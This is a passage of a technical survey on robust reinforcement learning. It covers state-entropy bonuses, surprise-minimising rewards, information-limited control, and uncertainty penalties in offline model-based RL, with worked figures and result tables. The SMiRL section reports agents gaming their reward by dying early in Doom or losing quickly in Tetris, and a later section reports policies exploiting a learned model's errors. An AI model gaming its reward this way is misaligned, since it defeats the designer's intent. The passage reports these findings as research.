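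The agents with the state bonus also had some action bonus, so it isn't obvious which one made them robust. Without the action bonus, training was unstable and results varied widely between runs. To separate the effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for another 2 million steps with the state bonus alone. Its action entropy fell considerably, but its return and state entropy held up, and it was about as robust as before. The action bonus therefore seems to have mattered mainly for keeping training stable, at least in Pusher.

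All these tests compared one bonus with another or with none, and didn't include a method that trains an adversary alongside the agent. They therefore don't show how the state bonus would compare with algorithms designed for robustness. Liu and colleagues later adapted the moved-goal test to Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. They moved the target by various distances after training, and their method for removing redundant rewards gave higher returns at every distance. But their agents had an action bonus, so the result doesn't show whether state entropy would help an arm find a moved target.

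### How many runs the bonus needs

The agent can compute its action entropy directly from its policy in each state it visits. State entropy depends on which states the agent visits over many rollouts (runs), so an estimate from only a few can be misleading.

Part of the difficulty is that estimating state entropy takes many more runs when there are many dimensions. With n runs, the error in an estimate of the return or the action entropy shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The error in the nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many runs for the return, but about 1,000 times as many for state entropy in ten dimensions. Measuring only selected features, such as the position of the puck, keeps D small.

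Too few runs can also reward the wrong behaviour. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this with a grid two squares high and six wide. Suppose the agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the top right. The agent can take the top row, which has 6 squares, go down, along the bottom row and up again, which takes 8, or zigzag through all 12.

An agent that uses the top and bottom routes equally often has a state entropy of 2.44 nats over many runs. The zigzag has only slightly more, 2.48, so a small penalty for each extra step would make the two-route policy better. If the algorithm computes entropy separately for each run, the two-route policy averages only 1.94, because each run uses only one route, while the zigzag still has 2.48. The bonus then favours a long, fixed path that one obstacle on any of its squares can block. An obstacle in the middle of the top row would stop only half the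 runs of the two-route policy.

Ashlag and colleagues measured the effect in Pusher. They always collected 32 runs per update, but varied the size of the groups they divided them into and looked for nearest neighbours only within a group. They also tuned the temperature separately for each group size, because neighbours are farther apart in smaller groups. With small groups, the state bonus lost most of its advantage over the action bonus. At 4 runs per group, the confidence interval for the state bonus included the average result for the action bonus. Ashlag and colleagues report that the state bonus can even do worse when the groups are too small.

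The n^(−1/D) rate alone can't explain this result, because the entropy in Pusher was over two coordinates, and with D = 2 its error shrinks at the same rate as the return's error. The preference for one long path seems a more likely cause, although the estimates may also be poor for other reasons when a group is small.

Performance on the original task hardly changed with the size of the groups. A designer who tested only that task would have missed the loss of robustness, so the test has to include disturbances. In simulation, the remedy can be as simple as comparing states across the whole batch. Large batches are harder to collect on hardware, where the 400 or so trials in which Minitaur learned to walk would fill only 12 batches of 32.

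### Getting by with fewer runs

Later work on state entropy has mostly concerned exploration, which aims to collect varied experience before anyone specifies a task, but it addresses the same estimation problem. *SEMDICE* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from stored experience instead of requiring new runs from the current policy. The algorithm also penalises abrupt changes in the distribution of visited states, which stabilises training and should limit the back-and-forth between rooms.

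Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoid the runs altogether. They maximise the entropy of state-action pairs, which is the state entropy plus the average action entropy. For deterministic dynamics, they write the share of time spent on each pair as a product:

d(s, a) = u(s, a) v(s, a)

The factor u depends on where the action can lead, and v on how the agent can get there. The per-step reward is −log(u v), so the algorithm needs values of u and v that are consistent with the reward they define. It finds them by repeating an update that combines the flow into each pair with the flow out of it. The researchers prove that this converges to a unique solution. A further loop gradually removes the effect of an entropy term.

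However, the algorithm needs a table of transitions, or a learned model of them, including which states and actions lead into each state. Adamczyk and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds, where such a table is easy to write down, but a robot with continuous positions has no such table. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) still describes estimating the distribution of visits as the main bottleneck in continuous spaces, and approximates that distribution with a trained function.

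Even a perfect estimate of state entropy wouldn't distinguish variety the agent chooses from variety caused by chance. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a starting state and two final states, in which the agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. One action, TEST, leads to a different final state in each world, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The other, RANDOM, leads to either final state with equal probability and reveals nothing.

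Within each world, TEST always leads to the same place, so RANDOM gives the higher state entropy (0.95 nats versus 0.33, with a discount of 0.9). An agent that maximises state entropy therefore always chooses RANDOM and never finds out which world it is in. Similarly, a robot could earn the bonus by hitting the puck against a rough edge that scatters it across the table, without learning a second route to the goal.

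## A bonus for predictable states and behaviour

Reversing the sign of the state entropy bonus rewards an agent for staying within a few familiar states. If the environment keeps disturbing it, the agent has to learn to counteract the disturbances. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), trained agents on this reward alone, with no information about the task. A later method, Robust Predictable Control, keeps the task reward and penalizes the agent for the information it takes from its sensors.

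### A reward for familiar states

SMiRL fits a model p to the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. The reward for a new state s is its log-probability under that model:

r(s) = log p(s)

In Tetris, pieces fall onto a board and pile up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. Here the model is a record of how often each square has been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, it adds −2.30 to the reward when full and −0.11 when empty. The board's reward is the sum over its squares.

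If d is the distribution of states the agent visits, the average reward is

E[ log p(s) ] = −H(d) − KL(d‖p).

When the model fits perfectly, the KL divergence is zero and the average reward equals minus the state entropy. With an imperfect model the average reward is lower than this, so maximising it still pushes the entropy down.

The same board can earn different rewards at different times. If the square in the example had been full 90% of the time, a full square would add −0.11 instead of −2.30. An agent that saw only the board couldn't tell these cases apart, so Berseth and colleagues include the model's parameters in the agent's state. They also include the number of states seen so far, because a new state changes a model based on 10 states much more than a model based on 1,000. With these additions, the reward follows a fixed rule, so standard algorithms apply.

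The agent can then also plan for how its actions will change the model. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the door to a safe room was in a different place each episode. The agent learned to search for the door, which meant more surprise at first but much less once it was inside. It found this strategy only with an extra bonus for exploration.

### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

To see where this reward might be useful, Berseth and colleagues compared the state entropy of SMiRL with that of a random agent and random network distillation (RND), a novelty-seeking method. Some of the entropy estimates are negative because they come from probability densities.

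| Game | Random | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, the game keeps changing whatever the agent does, so a random agent has nearly as much entropy as one that seeks novelty, and only skilful play reduces it. Berzerk has little entropy to remove, and in River Raid, SMiRL ended up with more entropy than the random agent.

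The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, and each piece had three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly, with no deaths, matching an agent trained directly to avoid dying. The game's own reward was −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, whereas SMiRL got feedback at every step. In the two Doom scenarios, enemies throw fireballs, and SMiRL learned to dodge them because explosions are unusual. The novelty-seeking agents got worse at both games as training went on.

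Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid in three situations: sliding towards a cliff at 1 m/s, standing on a treadmill that moved backwards at 1 m/s, and balancing on a pedestal while random forces and thrown boxes hit it. SMiRL reduced the share of episodes with a fall in all three, averaged over 12 training runs. On the treadmill, the humanoid didn't learn a good walking gait until the researchers added a novelty bonus to SMiRL. The two rewards can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

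The agents faced the same kinds of disturbance in training and testing, so the results show that agents can learn from this reward to resist disturbances they have practised against, but not that they would be robust to changes they have never encountered. Berseth and colleagues suggest that penalising unusual behaviour might also limit the damage from a badly specified reward, but they didn't test this.

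The agent could also exploit the reward by ending the game early. In Doom it died as soon as it could, because that returned it to the familiar starting view, and in Tetris it could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower. To prevent this, the researchers made the Doom player invulnerable. In Tetris they cleared the board after a loss but let the episode and the model continue. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with the action entropy bonus, which the agent could exploit by prolonging a run.

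### Doing nothing in a quiet world

One objection to rewarding predictability is that doing nothing is often the most predictable behaviour. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that an agent reaches the lowest possible entropy by not acting if nothing disturbs it. Researchers call this the dark room problem, after an agent that finds a dark, silent room and never leaves.

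Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. In a maze where nothing else moved, an agent trained to minimise surprise stood still, while one trained to maximise it found the goal. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the surprise minimiser scored zero. But when the environment contained randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught them, which removed the source of surprise, and the maximiser left them alone.

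Always seeking surprise isn't a solution either, because the agent may get stuck watching something random, such as static on a television. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations and can divide its time freely visits each state in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of what it sees there. A screen of static with 3 nats of entropy would get about 20 times as many visits as a blank wall.

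To fix this, they let two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy earns log p for each observation during its turn, and the Explore policy earns the negative of Control's total. Explore therefore learns to find situations that Control can't easily make predictable, and Control learns to handle them. In one example, Control learned to lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler schedule, in which a single network is trained to seek surprise for half of each episode and avoid it for the other half.

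Neither schedule adapts to the environment. Hugessen and colleagues instead choose one direction per episode, and favour whichever makes the most difference compared with acting at random:

| H(agent) − H(random) | / H(random)

If random behaviour has an entropy of 10, and the agent can lower it to 8 by avoiding surprise or raise it to 13 by seeking surprise, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the agent learns to seek surprise. This rule worked well in the maze, in Tetris and in a large field of butterflies. In a small field, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, the rule led the agent to seek surprise, and the agent avoided the butterflies. The rule selects the objective that gives the agent more control over entropy, which isn't always the useful one.

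Most of these methods are for agents with no task reward. A task reward gives the agent a reason to move, and adding a small bonus for low surprise can make its behaviour steadier. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) gave this bonus a weight of about 0.12 in a simulation of energy demand, and energy use was more consistent than with PPO alone. Designers can also decide in advance what counts as familiar. Berseth and colleagues started the model with eight recordings of walking, and a humanoid that also had a walking reward learned faster and fell less.

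Even in a dangerous world, the reward can fail to produce the behaviour a designer wants. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares mice with artificial agents that have to avoid a predator. Mice tend to wait when they enter a new area or can't see the predator. The SMiRL agent didn't learn to wait at the entrance, and the paper attributes this to SMiRL penalising surprise in every transition. The paper instead uses a penalty that grows when Q-values differ sharply between actions, as they do when the predator appears.

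### Paying for information

SMiRL penalises even a perfectly regular walk if it passes through many states. A robot that circles through eight positions has a state entropy of log 8, or 2.08 nats, although its next position is exactly predictable. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) instead penalises the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the current one, which is zero for the circling robot.

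Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, penalise a related quantity, the information that the agent has to take from its sensors because it couldn't predict it. Their method, RPC, trains three networks together. An encoder φ turns each state s into a code z, a short list of numbers, with some randomness. The policy chooses actions from z alone. A model m predicts the next code from the current code and action. The reward is

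r(s, a) + λ [ log m(z′|z, a) − log φ(z′|s′) ]

where λ is the price of information. Averaged over codes, the bracket is minus the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the model's prediction. If both are Gaussians of the same width and their centres are d standard deviations apart, the cost is d²/2 nats. An observation that differs from the prediction by one standard deviation costs 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, and one that differs by three costs 6.5 bits.

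The designer sets a budget of bits. λ rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't, much as the temperature adjusts in soft actor-critic. The agent can save bits by improving its predictions, ignoring details, or avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a driving simulation, agents with tight budgets overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, they kept more than 30 m behind the car in front, because driving within 15 m took more bits per observation.

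### Acting without sensors

When an observation is missing, the agent can give the policy the predicted code in place of the one from the encoder. RPC has trained the policy to need little more than that prediction, so the substitution should do little harm. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that never looks again after the start loses at most

R_max √(C/2)

of its expected return, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information used over a whole run, in nats. A total of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10% of R_max. But 0.3 bits per observation, a typical budget in the experiments, adds up to about 21 nats with a discount of 0.99. The formula then allows a loss of more than three times R_max, which is no guarantee at all when rewards are positive.

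The evidence is therefore mainly experimental. Eysenbach and colleagues first tested how much reward an agent could get using little information per observation. On a simulated two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation, RPC had a return of 3,562. An information bottleneck, which penalizes the information from each observation separately and does not reward prediction, reached about 530, and a version with memory reached 1,978.

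They then randomly dropped observations on the walker and on HalfCheetah, although none of the agents had trained with gaps. All the methods did about equally well with complete observations. As more went missing, RPC kept a higher return than the others, including ordinary policies that used a separately trained model to fill the gaps. Those policies had predictions too, which suggests that training the policy and the model together matters.

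Corrupted observations are a different problem, because the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. A policy that ignores most of its input will usually ignore a random error too. On HalfCheetah, a policy with 0.3 bits per observation used only 2 of the 50 numbers in its encoding. An adversary can still target the details that the policy uses, so Eysenbach and colleagues tested deliberately chosen errors on Ant, a four-legged robot. Policies limited to fewer bits received more reward under these attacks. When an adversary altered the robot's actual state instead, agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

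Policies with small bit budgets also coped better with a heavier Ant and with slippery ground. These changes were larger than in earlier studies, because standard reinforcement learning already handled the usual ones. Eysenbach and colleagues compared the compressed policies with uncompressed ones rather than with methods designed for robustness, and they don't claim that compression is the best way to make policies robust. They also report that policies with small bit budgets often earn less reward on the original task.

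### Later tests

That cost was severe when You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, tested RPC on harder robots. Their own method, TERL, rewards actions that a model can predict from the previous action and from the codes of the states before and after:

r(s, a) + α log q(a | z, z′, a_prev)

TERL builds on soft actor-critic and keeps its action entropy bonus. Each method was trained 20 times on each of six tasks. The first column below gives the score on one task, a walking humanoid, and the other columns give the share of its undisturbed score that each method kept across all six tasks.

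| Method | Humanoid score | Half mass | 1.5 times mass | Strongest action noise | Strongest observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 317 | 69.7% | 73.2% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| RPC | 53 | 73.7% | 78.7% | 90.7% | 79.9% |
| TERL | 479 | 75.5% | 80.3% | 90.1% | 78.8% |

Both predictable methods kept somewhat more of their score than soft actor-critic when the mass changed, but the differences under noise were only one or two percentage points. TERL's much higher scores under disturbance come mostly from its higher undisturbed scores. With moderate observation noise, for example, You and colleagues report normalised scores of 0.92 for TERL and 0.57 for RPC, but TERL kept 92.9% of its undisturbed score and RPC kept 91.9%.

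RPC's low humanoid score may partly reflect slow learning, since You and colleagues trained it for 1 million steps, while the original experiments ran for 3 million. A poor reimplementation is a less likely explanation, because the original code scored even lower, at 2.

Other recent work limits information through the training loss instead of the reward. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) recommends starting with weak compression, so the agent has rich information while it explores, then strengthening it for robustness. It warns that strong compression may remove useful cues. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) finds that the form of the limit strongly affects success. Its policy did better when it received a limited number of pieces of visual information, with their content determined by the instruction. This raised average success on LIBERO, a set of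 robot manipulation tasks, from 83.2% to 97.0%. A KL penalty towards a fixed distribution lowered success. RPC also uses a KL penalty, but towards a prediction that changes with the situation.

### More entropy or less

Eysenbach and colleagues show that maximum-entropy RL is a special case of RPC in which the code is the action itself and the model predicts all actions with equal probability. The information penalty then becomes the familiar penalty for departing from uniform behaviour, so a low penalty means varied actions. RPC normally penalises the agent for departing from its own prediction, so a low penalty means that the sensors add little to what the agent already predicted.

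The two kinds of robustness can coexist. Suppose an agent picks one of two corridors at random and then walks steadily to the end. Over many runs its state entropy is high, and a wall across one corridor stops only half of the runs. Within a run, each position follows from the previous position and action, so the agent could finish with its camera switched off. The random choice need not reduce RPC's predictability bonus, because its model takes the agent's action as an input.

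Predictability and robustness conflict when the agent needs its sensors to notice that the world has changed. An agent that relies on its predictions could walk into a new wall because it expects an open corridor. The robustness tests of Robust Predictable Control (RPC) changed the observations, the mass and the friction, and pushed the robot into unexpected states, but did not block its route.

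## A penalty for uncertainty about the environment model

Robust Predictable Control uses a learned model's predictions in place of missing observations. A learned model can also replace the whole environment during training, which helps when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as with a car in traffic. The designer then has only a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, recorded while some other policy was acting. Learning from such a dataset without collecting more data is called offline reinforcement learning.

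The model-based approach fits a model of the dynamics to the data, then trains a policy on simulated runs inside that model. The model is usually accurate near the data and unreliable elsewhere, and training favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten untried pushes are each worth 3, and the model's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 6.1 on average, so the agent chooses a push because its error is high. An agent that could act in the real environment would try the push and correct the model, but an offline agent gets no new data, so the error remains.

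Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) saw this problem in *MOReL* when they trained simulated robots inside learned models without any safeguard. At first, the policies did about as well as those from earlier offline methods. But on three of the four robots, performance could collapse after a few hundred more updates, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit the models' errors.

### The penalised reward

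Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent can choose between two actions. The first has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 4, and the second has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Their penalised scores are 1 and 2.5, so the agent takes the second action. If the uncertainties are upper limits on the error, the first action's reward could be anywhere from 1 to 9 and the second's anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, so the agent has chosen the action with the higher guaranteed reward despite its lower predicted reward.

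### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

In a task with many steps, an error in the dynamics affects everything that follows, so the proof has to convert errors about the next state into errors in the return. Let T be the real dynamics and T̂ the model's, and assume that the reward function is known. For a given policy, let η be its real return, η̂ its return in the model, and V(s) its real value from state s onward. The amount by which the model overrates the next state is

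G(s, a) = E_T̂[ V(s′) ] − E_T[ V(s′) ].

For example, a push might lead to a good spot worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end worth 0, for an expected value of 9. If the model predicts the good spot with certainty, G is 10 − 9 = 1.

Now imagine a run that follows the model for the first t steps and the real dynamics from then on. With t = 0 its expected return is η, and as t grows it approaches η̂. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected return by γ^(t+1) times the average of G at that step. Adding up all these changes gives

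η̂ − η = E_model[ Σ γ^(t+1) G(s_t, a_t) ].

Since η̂ is the discounted sum of rewards in the model, rearranging gives

η = E_model[ Σ γ^t ( r − γG ) ] ≥ E_model[ Σ γ^t ( r − γ|G| ) ].

The agent can't compute G, because it depends on the real values and the real dynamics. But if no reward is larger than r_max in size, no value is larger than r_max/(1 − γ), and so

|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) × d(s, a),

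where d(s, a) is the sum over next states of |T̂(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, a)|. Finally, suppose that u(s, a) is at least d(s, a) everywhere, and set λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ). Then λu is at least γ|G|, and

η ≥ E_model[ Σ γ^t ( r − λu ) ].

The right-hand side is the return that the agent maximises in training, so the policy's return in the real environment will be at least that high. The bound holds for all real dynamics within u of the model. It therefore covers an uncertainty set of dynamics without the need to train an adversary.

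The λ in the proof is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, it is 99, so a total error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities gives a penalty of 0.99, almost as much as the largest possible reward. λ is this large because the proof covers the case where the misplaced probability belongs to the worst possible state.

A lower bound would be useless if it made the agent refuse to do anything, so Yu and colleagues also compare the learned policy with every alternative. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u over the runs of policy π in the model. The model may underrate π by up to λε(π), and the penalty takes away another λε(π), so the penalised return of π is at most 2λε(π) below its real return. The learned policy has the highest penalised return, and therefore

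η(learned) ≥ η(π) − 2λ ε(π) for every π.

Suppose one policy would earn 100 in the real environment with λε = 20, and another would earn 70 with λε = 2. The learned policy is guaranteed to earn at least 66, because the second policy gives a bound of 66 and the first gives only 60. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, since the model is most accurate in the states it visited. The learned policy should therefore not do much worse than the data-collecting policy.

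### Estimating the model's error

Calculating d requires knowing the real dynamics, so MOPO instead trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. It sets u to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts.

MOPO's u estimates aleatoric uncertainty, but the proof requires an upper bound on the model's error. If the five models from the first section each predict noise of 1 cm for both pushes, u is 1 cm for the unusually hard push, where their predictions ranged from 4 to 15 cm, and also for the familiar push, where they lay between 9.8 and 10.2 cm. In practice the predicted noise tends to rise away from the data, but this isn't guaranteed. MOPO's u can also exceed the model's error, since a perfect model of a jittery motor has no error but still gives a positive u.

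Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, and they treat λ as a setting to tune. It should be larger if u tends to underestimate the error and smaller if u tends to overestimate it. But no finite λ restores the bound if the networks make wrong predictions with high certainty, because the penalty is then close to zero.

### Results with and without new behaviour

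The main test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Twelve of these datasets come from three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker. For each robot, one dataset comes from a random policy, one from a half-trained policy, one from the stored experience of a policy in training, and one from a mixture that includes a fully trained policy. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

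MOPO builds on MBPO, a model-based method without a penalty, so comparing the two shows roughly what the penalty adds. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. The exception was the expert mixture for Hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and imitating the data scored 111.9. MOPO was also weak on data from half-trained policies. On the walker it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little to learn a good model from.

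Staying close to the data doesn't help when the task requires behavior that isn't in the data. To test this, the researchers took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running. They also took recordings of Ant learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at a 30-degree angle. The table gives returns on the new tasks.

| Task | Best run in the data | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
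|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 871 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

The jumping result is good evidence that the penalty allows new behaviour, because MOPO more than doubled the best return in the data. On the Ant task, MOPO beat the best recorded run by only 9%. The comparison with MBPO, the same method without the penalty, matters more there because MBPO failed almost completely.

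In all these tests, the policy acted in the same simulator that had produced the data. The penalty is meant to protect against uncertainty due to limited data about that environment, not against later changes to it. If the friction changed after data collection, the networks could all make similar predictions based on the old friction, and the penalty would then be small even where the policy was about to fail.

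### Ending the run in unknown regions

MOReL, from the same year, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It measures the largest difference between any two of its four models' predictions, which would be 11 cm for the hard push and 0.4 cm for the familiar one. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the simulated run moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent receives −κ at every step forever. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from HALT is −100.

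With a gradual penalty, a high enough predicted reward can outweigh the uncertainty. In the choice between two actions, the agent would take the first if its predicted reward rose from 5 to 7, which would give it a penalised score of 3. With an uncertainty threshold of 2, the agent would never take that action, whatever its predicted reward. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage of the gradual penalty, because the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

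Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and perfect planning, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γ^τ],

where R_max is the largest possible reward and τ is the step at which the best policy first enters an unknown region. The first factor is the whole range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.7% of that range if the best policy stays in known regions for 500 steps, but the formula allows 90% if it leaves them after 10. They also prove that no method that learns only from the dataset can do much better in the worst case. Adding caution can't replace data on what a good policy would do.

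On the twelve D4RL datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL scored higher on all eight Hopper and Walker datasets, and MOPO on all four HalfCheetah datasets. The methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Later tables list MOPO at 70.3 on the same robots and types of data, though these scores can't be compared directly with those from 2020. The higher score makes it even less likely that the form of the penalty explains the whole gap.

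### Which uncertainty to penalise

MOPO and MOReL each use a measure of uncertainty that was chosen largely because it worked. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well several such measures tracked the models' real errors. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on data that other policies had collected from the same robot.

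The other test covered errors that a policy had learned to exploit. The researchers trained policies inside the models without a penalty and picked those whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed each simulated step in the real simulator to see where the robot would have gone. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the real error, where 1 means the measure ranks all the errors correctly.

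| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

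The ensemble standard deviation combines the average predicted noise with the spread of the predicted means. It is 3.8 cm for the hard push and 1.0 cm for the familiar one. It had the highest correlation in every column, though its lead over the MOPO and MOReL measures was small. All three did noticeably worse on HalfCheetah once a policy had exploited the model, which is when a penalty is most needed. The proof also requires much more than a high rank correlation, because a measure can rank all the errors correctly and still underestimate every one.

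All these measures concern the next state, but an error there matters only if it changes the return. If the models disagree by 4 cm about where the puck will stop in the middle of the table, every predicted spot may be equally good. Near the edge, a difference of 1 cm can decide whether the puck falls off. The quantity G in the proof reflects whether an error changes the return, but MOPO loses this property by replacing the real values with the largest possible one.

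MOBILE, a method from 2023, brings the values back in. As Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, MOBILE samples several possible next states from the model and computes the critic's learning target for each:

r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The penalty is the spread of these targets. It is close to zero in the middle of the table and large near the edge. The penalty relies on the critic, which can also be wrong, but it improved the results. In the newer results tables, MOBILE averages 80.0 on the twelve datasets, compared with 70.3 for MOPO.

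Akgül and colleagues object that the penalty is noisy. MOBILE uses 10 samples, and a variance estimated from 10 normally distributed samples is typically off by nearly half. Their alternative, MOMBO, calculates the spread without sampling. It treats the next state as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the critic's network layer by layer. Many of the network's units replace negative inputs with zero. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and MOMBO treats this output as normally distributed in the next layer. The result is approximate, partly because MOMBO ignores correlations between units, but repeating the calculation gives the same result. MOMBO learned faster than the sampling methods and reached about the same final performance, so the noise seems to have mainly slowed learning.

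The model can also be wrong in a way that none of these penalties corrects. A puck that reaches a post may bounce left or right, and a network trained to minimise its average error may predict a position in between, which is inside the post. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore train an energy function E(s, a, s′) that is low for plausible next states and high for implausible ones. To make it precise near the data, they create slightly wrong next states and train the function to give them higher energy than the real ones.

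Their method ends a simulated run if even the most plausible next state it can find has energy above a threshold. Otherwise, it penalises the ensemble's disagreement about the value of the next state. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to be valid only in the low-energy region, which is a weaker assumption than MOPO's. However, the average score of 80.8 is barely higher than MOBILE's 80.0, and the preprint's conclusion leaves the size of the improvement blank.

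### Training without the penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether the reward needs a penalty. They treat each model in the ensemble as a possible version of the real world and maximise the average return over all of them. The agent has a memory, so it can work out which version it is in while acting in the real environment.

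Their simplest example is a slot machine with two arms. In the data, the first arm gives 1 point half the time, and there are no records of the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulls the first arm all 100 times, however good the second arm is. An agent without a penalty can try the second arm and then decide. If the second arm gives a point only 10% of the time, the agent loses about 4 points out of an expected 50 by trying it ten times. If it gives a point 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40 by switching to it. The penalty therefore improves the worst case but lowers the average, as with the policies on ten tables in the first section.

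Without a penalty, something else has to stop the critic from overrating unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues do this with very long simulated runs. After H simulated steps, the target for the critic is

r̂₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H).

After H steps, errors in Q have a weight of γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Errors in the model accumulate over long runs, so the method, called NEUBAY, ends a run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It then uses Q for the rest of the return and, unlike MOReL, doesn't penalize the agent for reaching that point. NEUBAY still depends on an uncertainty estimate, but uses it to decide when to end a run instead of putting it in the reward.

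In most tasks, at least a quarter of the simulated runs lasted 64 steps or more, and on some datasets 512 or more. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to end runs earlier, the average score on the twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5, and the critic badly overestimated returns. Lu and colleagues had already found that much longer runs usually helped when combined with larger penalties. An agent without memory still averaged 75.8 on these robots, so the good scores there probably come more from the long runs than from adapting after training.

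Ni and colleagues tested the penalty directly by adding it back with different weights. NeoRL is a similar collection of datasets with less varied behaviour. The last two rows leave out tasks where the method scored zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
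| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

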